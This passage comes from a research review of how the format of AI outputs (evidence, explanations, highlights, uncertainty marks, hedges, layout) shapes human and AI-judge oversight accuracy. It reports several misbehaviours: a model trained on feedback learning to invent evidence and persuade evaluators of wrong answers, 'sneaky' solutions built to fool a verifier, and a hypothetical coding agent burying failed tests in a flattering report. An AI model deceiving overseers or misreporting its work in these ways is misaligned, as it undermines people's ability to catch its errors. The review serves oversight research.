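|---|---|
| People who read both arguments | 73% |
| People who didn't | 69% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Reading the arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy. It did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

In the researchers' planned test, people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general. Someone who started at 50% would have ended up about 74% sure of the model's answer with the arguments, and 83% sure without them. The researchers had expected the arguments to help people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but found no reliable evidence of this. The arguments may mostly have made people more sceptical, which would help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right.

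The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which measures how far probabilities are from what turns out to be true (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. If an overseer uses these probabilities in a later decision, such as whether to ask for a second opinion, reading both sides could therefore make that decision worse.

Questioning the model sometimes helped. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In a second study, however, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

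Opposing arguments gave the least encouraging result in the DeepMind experiment. People who saw two full outputs, one for each verdict, were 64.9% accurate, which is no better than with no assistance and reliably worse than with evidence (p = 0.003). The arguments neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored them because they contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The fact-checker also wasn't trained to argue for both sides, so a system trained to debate might do better. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier studies debate helped when the AI systems had information the judge lacked, such as a passage the judge couldn't read, whereas their own raters could look up the facts.

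### Recommendations with reasons attached

In all the experiments so far, each answer was either right or wrong. Many overseers instead review recommendations on matters of judgment, such as which applications to reject. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

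Evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. Adding a rationale made them follow the recommendation more often, especially when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal, but didn't improve their decisions further. There was some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer version of the paper goes further and concludes that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly goes against the AI. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The panel's opinion is probably a reasonable standard for a first screening, though it doesn't prove that those proposals would have succeeded.

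In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing a proposal on objective criteria overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. The two findings can be reconciled if a rationale helps the few people who examine it and sways the many who don't. But people who examine a rationale closely may already doubt it, so this doesn't show that getting everyone to read more carefully would produce more correct overrides.

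The persuasiveness of an explanation may matter little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) varied it in a large experiment and found no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with showing only the AI's prediction. The explanations increased reliance on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Medicine may have the same problem. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good in a study of doctors and members of the public.

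### Help with finding and help with deciding

Irons and colleagues explain the difference between passages and explanations with a distinction from older research on automation. A system can help people find information or help them decide what to do. Help with finding information usually improves performance, but help with deciding is riskier because people pay less attention to the task, know less about the situation, and are then worse at noticing when the system is wrong.

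Passages and quotations shorten what Larkin and Simon call search, the work of finding relevant information, but the overseer still has to judge whether the answer follows. A verdict makes that judgment for the overseer, and an explanation gives reasons to accept it. This would explain the DeepMind result, since people had the same evidence with and without the verdict but had less need to use it when they saw the verdict.

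Whether an explanation helps probably depends partly on how much effort it takes to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text by reading the text or by studying the AI's explanation. Both were equally hard, so people tended to accept the answer without doing either. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. A short quotation that settles a claim is simpler, but a paragraph of reasoning about several sources often isn't.

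However, it can be sensible to follow the AI if the only goal is to get the most answers right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, so someone who always copied its verdict would have beaten the average person shown either passages or explanations. The same was true of the model in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

But an overseer who always defers adds nothing to the AI's verdict. People improved on the AI in the DeepMind experiment because they made partly different mistakes, and a display that leads them to copy its verdicts removes this advantage. This is a stronger reason to prefer showing evidence than the small and uncertain gain in average accuracy.

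Evidence can still mislead the overseer, because a model usually chooses it. Software confirmed that the DeepMind fact-checker's quotations appeared word for word in the search results, but exact quotations can give a false impression if the model leaves out others that contradict them. None of these experiments used a model that selected evidence to mislead people. A model rewarded when people accept its answers could learn to select quotations this way, just as the model in the study by Wen and colleagues learned to write more convincing arguments.

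These results also show little about the effect of format alone, because the displays differed in content. Even in the CSIRO experiment, the three passages were only part of what people with the whole article could read. To isolate format, an experiment would have to give everyone the same evidence, reasoning and verdict and change only the arrangement, for example by putting the verdict above the evidence for some people and below it for others.

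## Highlights, warnings and writing style

Highlighting comes close to a pure change of format, because it can leave every word of an answer as it was. Its effect depends partly on what the colour stands for. Suppose a model summarises a company's accounts and writes "Revenue rose 12% to $4.1 million." An interface could colour "12%" for three different reasons:

- **Source:** the figure comes from the accounts, where the same colour marks it.
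- **Warning:** a checker couldn't confirm the figure, or the model was unsure of it.
- **Emphasis:** the figure is important.

A mark that shows a figure's source mainly reduces search, in Larkin and Simon's sense, since readers could find the 12% in the accounts themselves. A warning adds a judgment they didn't have, while emphasis adds only someone's opinion about what matters. Readers who don't know which kind of mark they are seeing may take any of the three as a sign that the figure is right.

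### Source highlights

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours. In the bathroom problem, "10 tiles" would have the same colour in the question and in the step that converts it to inches.

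To test the effect on readers, Nguyen and colleagues took 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published rates:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
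|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| c (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Students were about 15 seconds faster with highlights, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without. They had to be more suspicious of an answer before rejecting it, and they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

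The evidence is stronger for the harm, a drop on wrong answers (p of about 0.01), than for the benefit, a gain on right ones (p of about 0.4). These p-values come from the published spread between students and assume that the two groups were about the same size.

A colour shows that a step used a fact from the question, but not that it used the fact correctly. For example, the mistake "60 inches is 6 feet" can come right after a correctly coloured "10 tiles". Students may have taken the colours as a sign of careful work. But the experiment had no group that saw meaningless colours, so colour alone might have had the same effect.

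Lawyers may react similarly. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues found that highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and cut their editing time. These results could mean the experts checked more efficiently or that they checked less.

### When a gain on average hides more missed errors

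Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still make people more accurate over a whole dataset, because models are right more often than not. If w is the share of wrong answers, highlights change accuracy by this many percentage points:

5.7 × (1 − w) − 17.4 × w

This is positive only if fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. Here is what would happen with 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, if the students' rates stayed the same:

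| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 |
| Right answers rejected | 140 | 191 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 78% |

Highlights prevent about 51 false alarms and let through about 17 more errors, so they are worthwhile only if a missed error does less than three times as much harm as a false alarm. (Accepting everything unread would give an accuracy of 90%.)

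The prompting method also makes models more accurate, which offsets some of the harm. But the model would have to make about 38% fewer mistakes for the number of accepted errors to stay the same. On the datasets Nguyen and colleagues used for the reader test, the method reduced mistakes by only about 6 to 14%, averaged over five models.

### Marking likely errors

Warning marks have produced better results, at least when the marks were mostly right. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Gosline, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), 140 of Accenture's research staff took part. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

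Orange highlights marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed things the prompt mentioned but the draft left out. Purple highlights marked text that matched the prompt and other sources, which suggested it was correct. One group saw all three colours ("full friction"), one saw only orange and blue ("medium friction"), and one saw no marks.

| | No marks | Orange and blue | All three |
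|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | no reliable difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | no reliable difference | 61% |

People who saw no marks also missed 31% more errors in the first task, and 10% more in the second, than people who saw marks. These are relative figures, and the article doesn't give the share of errors each group missed.

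The purple highlights seem to have slowed people down without helping them. People had to work out what a third colour meant, and it drew their attention to text that probably didn't need it. The blue list looks more useful, because overseers miss omissions when they check an answer claim by claim.

Humans helped produce the marks, so current software might not do as well. The article doesn't report how often people deleted true statements because they were orange. All three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the kinds of error to look for, so the marks seem to have helped with these two drafts without making people feel better prepared to check others.

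In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) tested a more mechanical task. They asked 187 people, mostly students, to check information that an AI had supposedly extracted from five CVs. In half of the groups, colours and lines linked each item to its place in the CV, and the display showed how certain the AI was. People in these groups found 93.2% of the errors, compared with 88.1% in the other groups.

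The certainty scores were low whenever an item was wrong, so people could have found the errors just by looking for low scores. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing misleading marks. Their design also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the source links. They base their predictions on signal detection theory but report only the share of errors found, so it is unclear whether people became better at telling correct items from wrong ones or just more willing to reject items.

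In the same experiment, people found 93.8% of errors when 40% of the items were wrong, but 87.7% when only 10% were. Showing the items in batches of four to six seemed to help when errors were rare (90.6% found, compared with 84.4% when everything appeared at once). Errors are usually rare in practice, so experiments in which half of the outputs are wrong may overstate the share of errors an overseer will catch.

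The team, from Göttingen and TU Dresden, followed this up with two more online experiments. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), they report that the information participants received before the task and the design of the display during it both significantly affected how well participants detected errors.

### Marking uncertainty

Software can rarely locate the errors in a model's output, but it can measure where the model was uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways to show this uncertainty. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

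One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's arguments with a score for each. The fourth saw a red background behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
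| No uncertainty shown | 52.8% | 18.0% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Score for the whole answer | 43.7% | 23.2% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Score for each argument | 49.4% | 18.4% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Red words | 41.7% | 11.9% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

No display made people reliably more accurate. Red words, which look like warnings, made people agree with the AI more. People could tell correct answers from incorrect ones (measured by d′) almost as well as they could without any marks, but they had a higher threshold for rejecting an answer. The evidence is modest, since the increase in agreement was barely statistically significant and was one of three comparisons with the unmarked display. The low d′ for the whole-answer score could be due to chance.

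One plausible explanation is that people trusted the words that weren't red. But a word's probability measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability between "often" and "frequently", which makes no difference to the reader, and then give a high probability to the wrong drug name. The display would mark the harmless word and leave the error unmarked.

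People who saw the diagram, however, clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But their judgments were no more accurate, and they took about as long.

### Errors that the marks miss

The central question in both studies is what happens to unmarked errors. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, automation researchers say people make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag, and an *error of commission* when they follow its incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both have occurred with older automated systems in settings such as aviation.

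Gosline and colleagues deliberately left some errors in the ChatGPT drafts unhighlighted, which could have answered the question for AI-written text, but they don't report a separate result for those errors in their article.

Whether marking errors helps an overseer depends on the share of errors marked. Suppose an overseer catches 60% of errors without marks. With marks, the overseer catches 90% of the marked errors but only 30% of the others, because unmarked text now seems safe. If the marks cover 80% of errors, the overseer catches 78% overall. If they cover 40%, the overseer catches 54%, which is worse than with no marks. With these figures, marks help only if they cover more than half of the errors.

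Marks based on a model's own uncertainty are the most worrying in this respect, because they miss the model's confident errors. An independent check could mark some of these. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggested using software to find and highlight such inconsistencies. This wouldn't catch an explanation that is wrong but consistent.

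An alternative is to tell overseers what kinds of error to look for, without marking any text. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers checked a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. The model often invented parts of real references, such as the journal name, but the experts rarely noticed. One noticed only because the model got the expert's own name wrong. Once they had a list of error types to check against, invented details were among the errors they identified most often. Because such a list applies to the whole answer, it doesn't imply that any part is free of errors.

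Simply warning people that an AI produced something may not make them more careful. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it.

### How a model words a correction

A model can detect an error without making it clear to the reader. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examined how seven models respond to requests containing a false statement. For example, a student might ask for search terms to study the hundred-year sunspot cycle (the real cycle is about eleven years).

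The models objected in 65% of their responses to requests like this. Typically, fewer than half of those responses said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used only indirect phrases, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29% of all responses, the models mixed objections with praise or agreement, and they usually put the objections second.

The researchers then tested how such responses affect readers. They recruited 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each worker rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's response to each, and rated the statements again. All five responses a worker read were of the same kind: explicit refutation, indirect objection, indirect objection after agreement or praise, or agreement or praise alone.

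| Ratings that called the false statement inaccurate after reading | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Indirect objection | 28.7% | 28.6% |

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even after a refutation, participants rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time.

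Chinese speakers differed in that only agreement or praise followed by an indirect objection reliably lowered their belief. This may be because they read indirect criticism differently, or because they were more educated than the other participants. The study spread 300 people over twelve combinations of language and response, with only about 25 in each, so the difference may not replicate.

Many readers probably never noticed the objection. The models' responses to such requests averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. The researchers had also disguised the purpose of the study by asking people to pick useful search terms from each response. An overseer looking for errors would presumably notice more.

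But the same thing can happen when a model reports on its own work. Suppose three tests failed, and a coding agent writes a page about its successful changes that mentions in the middle that "some of the tests may benefit from further attention". Readers would be much less likely to miss "Three tests failed" in the first line. The experiment supports the plain wording for English and German readers, but it didn't test the position separately. Because every statement in it was false, it also can't show whether blunt refutations would make readers doubt true statements.

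When the researchers made responses begin with "Wait a minute", the models objected more often to false statements, but sometimes also to true ones.

The wording of a hedge can change how well it works. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

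Hedges help an overseer only if the model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that goes with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to science questions. "I think" averages 71% and "I'm confident" 65%, though most readers would assume the reverse. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models explained their reasoning and reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the explanation's quality. Those models are old, but a developer who wants overseers to use a model's hedges should first check that its hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers.

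### Length, fluency and confident tone

Researchers have worried about writing style since the first popular chatbots. In 2023, Samia Kabir and colleagues studied ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow. Readers missed 39% of the wrong answers, and those who preferred ChatGPT's answers praised them as thorough and well written. A year later, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human feedback made evaluators accept more of its wrong answers.

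Neither result isolates the effect of style. Kabir and colleagues didn't show readers the same mistakes in clumsier prose. The model in the study by Wen and colleagues had also learned to invent evidence, which can mislead evaluators regardless of style.

The closest thing to a controlled test since then is an experiment by Marusich and Dhooghe, in which more persuasive explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy. But the explanations still increased over-reliance, so even explanations that aren't especially persuasive may do harm.

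Long outputs seem to hide errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a wordy display of an agent's steps. The 47-line responses in *Pushback in a Haystack* suggest the same problem. In both cases, however, the errors or corrections might have been hard to spot in a short text too.

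Fluent answers may also contain fewer of the self-contradictions that helped people catch wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues. If training removes these contradictions but leaves the answers wrong, overseers lose one of the few signs of error they can see without checking a source, and asking the model to write less confidently wouldn't restore it.

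## How format affects AI overseers

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with instructions, the output to check, and sometimes a source document, a reference answer or a checklist. It returns a score, a list of errors or a choice between two answers. The result can depend on how the output is laid out, how the instructions and evidence are arranged, and what form the judge's answer must take.

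A newer kind of judge, the *typed decision model*, takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that a typical language-model judge costs 37 times as much per judgment, so developers have a strong reason to switch.

### Markdown and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides the clearest test of layout. Five judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. One answer was in plain prose and the other in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. In a second test, one answer in each pair was nearly three times as long as the other but added no new facts.

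Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the Markdown (or longer) answer minus the share in which it chose the other answer, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
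| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. With so few people and pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points, but the highest judge rates are still clearly above it.

A judge's preference for Markdown between equally good answers matters most when a developer uses the judge to rank models of similar quality, because the model with more bullet points may win. This preference doesn't show that Markdown makes a judge overlook errors. The judges tested for it date from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges but didn't include Markdown.

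### Order, padding and citations in newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues tested five language-model judges from 2026 (including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5), two older ones, and eight typed decision models. They changed one thing about a pair of answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt twice.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 language models, compared with at least 21 in 100 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Answer order biased all eight typed decision models despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it, and the worst changed 24 in 100 verdicts.

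Soumik found that the order of answers had almost no effect, even for GPT-4o, probably because the test used two identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. A judge that picks the first answer only when it can't decide between two different ones would pass that test. A test that swaps the order of two different answers is closer to how developers use judges.

The bias towards length seems to have reversed. All five 2026 language models marked down the better answer too often when someone had padded it. But some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable, because the better answer's only advantage was clarity, which padding reduces.

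Judges have also become suspicious of citations. The typical typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time with no citations, 81% when an invented citation was added to the worse answer, and 41% when one was added to the better answer. The 2026 language models were also less likely to pick the better answer when it carried an invented citation. Distrust of invented sources may be sound judgment, and only a test with real citations could show whether it is a bias. As the 81% shows, a benchmark that puts citations only on worse answers makes a suspicious judge look accurate.

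Emotional tone had the strongest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

### Direct comparisons with people

Few experiments have shown people and AI judges the same material in the same formats. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports that both preferred longer responses in spoken conversations, by 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges. The study did not control the length of these responses, so the longer ones may have been better.

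Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, ran a proper experiment. They asked 25 students and several models to rate Chinese image captions from 0 to 100. Each caption contained one mistake, such as the wrong colour of shirt. The rater saw either the photograph or a correct caption for comparison. These averages follow from the paper's statistical estimates:

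| Average score for a wrong caption | With the photograph | With a correct caption |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 79 |
| Doubao | 32 | 61 |

Both models were far more lenient when the reference was text, while people's judgments hardly changed. The wrong caption differed from the correct one by a single Chinese character, so the models may have been rating how similar the two sentences looked. The main experiment used only eight images and old models, but it shows that a format that barely affects people can greatly affect an AI judge.

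### Correcting for layout and order

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask twice, swapping the answers the second time. Averaging a typed decision model's two probabilities removes the bias completely, since each answer appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Calling a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree works less well when one answer is clearly better. In Soumik's study, this rule cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on deliberately misleading pairs that each had a clear winner, because every tie counted as a mistake. A developer could instead have a person review the pairs on which the verdicts disagree.

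A judge's preference for Markdown is harder to correct by prompting. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik also combined step-by-step analysis with scores on five criteria and presented the answers in both orders. This raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown was 0.73, slightly above the original 0.68. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still be just as biased by layout. For comparing models, Soumik recommends putting both answers into the same layout before judging, which removes the layout difference.

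### Telling a judge how many errors to expect

A single number in the instructions can determine how many errors a judge reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven known language errors. The passages stayed the same, but the prompt came in five versions. Here is the average number of errors that four of the models reported, minus the true number:

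| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there are errors | +1.2 | +7.3 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| States that there are errors | +2.1 | +7.9 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| Gives the true number | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Gives a number two too high | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| Gives a number two too low | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −3.0 |

The GPT and Claude models reported almost exactly the number they were given. That number barely changed what the two Gemini models reported, but they missed so many errors under every prompt that this isn't clearly a strength.

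In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first reported only "theirselves", which should be "themselves". When the prompt gave the number of errors as six, it reported the same error and invented five more, four of them spaces before punctuation marks. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11, but only two when the prompt gave a number that was too low.

Telling the models the true number of errors made their proofreading look much better but improved it only slightly. In a second test on 83 of the passages, a score based only on the number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for making the right corrections rose by 0.04 (both run from 0 to 1).

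The number seems mainly to affect how readily a judge reports errors. GPT-4o scored higher on correct edits when given a number that was too low than when given none (0.44 compared with 0.36). That score penalises wrong corrections more than missed ones, so a judge can raise it just by reporting fewer errors.

Yang recommends leaving expected counts out of the prompt and scoring judges on which errors they find rather than how many. An instruction such as "list three problems" probably carries the same risk. But every passage in the study contained at least three errors, so it doesn't show how often a stated number would make a judge invent errors in flawless work, which would matter most to a developer.

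### Tables as text

Language models usually receive a table as a string of characters, which software can write in several ways. Here are three encodings of the same small table:

```
CSV        run,errors
           A,12
           B,7

Markdown   | run | errors |
           |-----|--------|
           | A   | 12     |
           | B   | 7      |

JSON       [{"run": "A", "errors": 12},
            {"run": "B", "errors": 7}]
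```

HTML, the language of web pages, puts a tag around each cell and can mark a cell that spans several columns.

For simple lookups, the choice of format often matters little. In *LTEM* (2026), models answered 81.2% of questions correctly with HTML and 80.8% with CSV, though CSV needed about 40% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). The ranking of formats also changed from one dataset to another.

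Models read complicated tables more accurately when the markup is more explicit. *TableEval* (2025) found that models scored about two points higher overall with HTML and LaTeX, a typesetting language, than with Markdown, mostly because they did better on questions about the table's structure, such as which cells were merged. In *TeleTables* (2026), most models did best with HTML. One model scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with a picture of the table.

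Repeating the column names in every row may help models read long tables. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON, which repeats them, did slightly better than Markdown and LaTeX, which name each column only once, at the top. In those formats, a model reading row 200 has to connect a number with a heading thousands of characters earlier. This is search in Larkin and Simon's sense. People would use the alignment of the columns to find the heading, but that alignment is mostly lost in a string of characters.

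All four studies measured answers to questions about tables. A judge that reads a table more accurately should catch more wrong numbers in a report based on it, but none of these studies tested that.

### Checklists and longer instructions

Some prompts give the judge a checklist and require a separate verdict on each criterion. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges evaluate AI agents' tool calls, compared a checklist prompt answered in JSON with a free-form prompt. With one pairing of judge and agent, the structured prompt scored 4.8 to 6.5 points higher. With another, it scored 3.9 points higher on easy tasks but 0.8 lower on hard ones. The structured prompt changed both the questions and the form of the answer, so it is unclear which change helped.

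Other results are weaker. Scoring five criteria before the verdict made little difference to most of Soumik's judges, and it cut Llama's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 66.5% to 58.5%. When Lukassen and colleagues split their instructions into six questions for the typed decision models, bias fell for one model and rose for another.

Longer instructions can also shift a judge's threshold while accuracy stays almost the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with two that added context, on a task of classifying answers as accurate or not. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's error counts and its "leniency" figures, taken as the share of mistakes in which the judge accepted a wrong answer:

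| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short added context | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long added context | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

The longest prompt prevented 81 misses but caused 150 extra false alarms. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop of 0.6 points and conclude that the prompt hardly mattered.

### Reasoning before the verdict

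Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when this step was removed. On hard comparisons, weaker models often got worse without it, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

How much step-by-step analysis helps depends heavily on the model. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on Soumik's misleading pairs from 74% to 87% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged at 83.5%, perhaps because Gemini already reasons before it answers. In *AgentJudgeBench*, switching one judge's reasoning on or off changed its results by no more than 0.2 points.

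Software also has to read the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), it failed to extract about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts, but almost none of another's. Enforcing a fixed format solves this but can change how a model reasons. The paper's solution is to have the judge write its reasoning before filling in the verdict, which seems a sensible default.

### The format a model writes in

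Format also affects the errors a model makes when it writes. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to turn pizza orders into a form that software can process. The software can ask the customer again if the result is unreadable, but if it is readable and wrong, the customer gets the wrong pizza. The researchers call a readable but wrong result a *silent error*.

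They tried six encodings of the same information. For "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese", the original encoding is a long nest of brackets, a short symbolic one is `p 1 +cheese pepperoni`, and one in plain words is `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`. Here is what happened to 1,357 orders written by people:

| | Qwen3.5-0.8B, brackets | Qwen3.5-0.8B, words | LFM2.5-350M, brackets | LFM2.5-350M, words |
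|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.8% | 87.5% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| Silent error | 10.3% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| Unreadable | 0.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Order refused | 3.3% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Plain words roughly halved silent errors. The share of correct orders rose by only 2 to 3 points, so most of the reduction came from more failures being visible. This is still useful because software catches unreadable orders without human attention.

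The symbolic encoding was about as short as the one in words, but the larger model got only 79.7% of orders right with it, so brevity doesn't explain the result. Negation explains part of the difference. When a customer asks for "no onions", the encoding in words keeps that phrase, while the others translate it into a symbol or a special bracket. The larger model made silent mistakes about negation in 2.0% of orders with the bracket encoding and 0.2% with the encoding in words.

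These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may handle all six encodings. But the finding is relevant to any system in which a model rewrites its reasoning as a graph or pseudo-code for an overseer, because an unfamiliar notation could add errors.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They used a large model to write solutions and a much smaller one to check them, and repeated two steps:

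1. The small model learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the small model, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it.

The sneaky solutions then become training material for the small model, so the same trick stops working in the next round.

In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. At the start, the large model wrote only two calculations, 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. After five rounds, it explained where each number came from. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which is harder to notice because the arithmetic is right.

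To see whether people benefited too, the researchers behind OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) had 75 people judge solutions, half of them correct, with 45 seconds for each. A model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on the original model's solutions. With the helpful solutions from the game, people ended up as accurate as with the original model, and faster than in earlier rounds.

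This limited the large model's accuracy gain to about half that of the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

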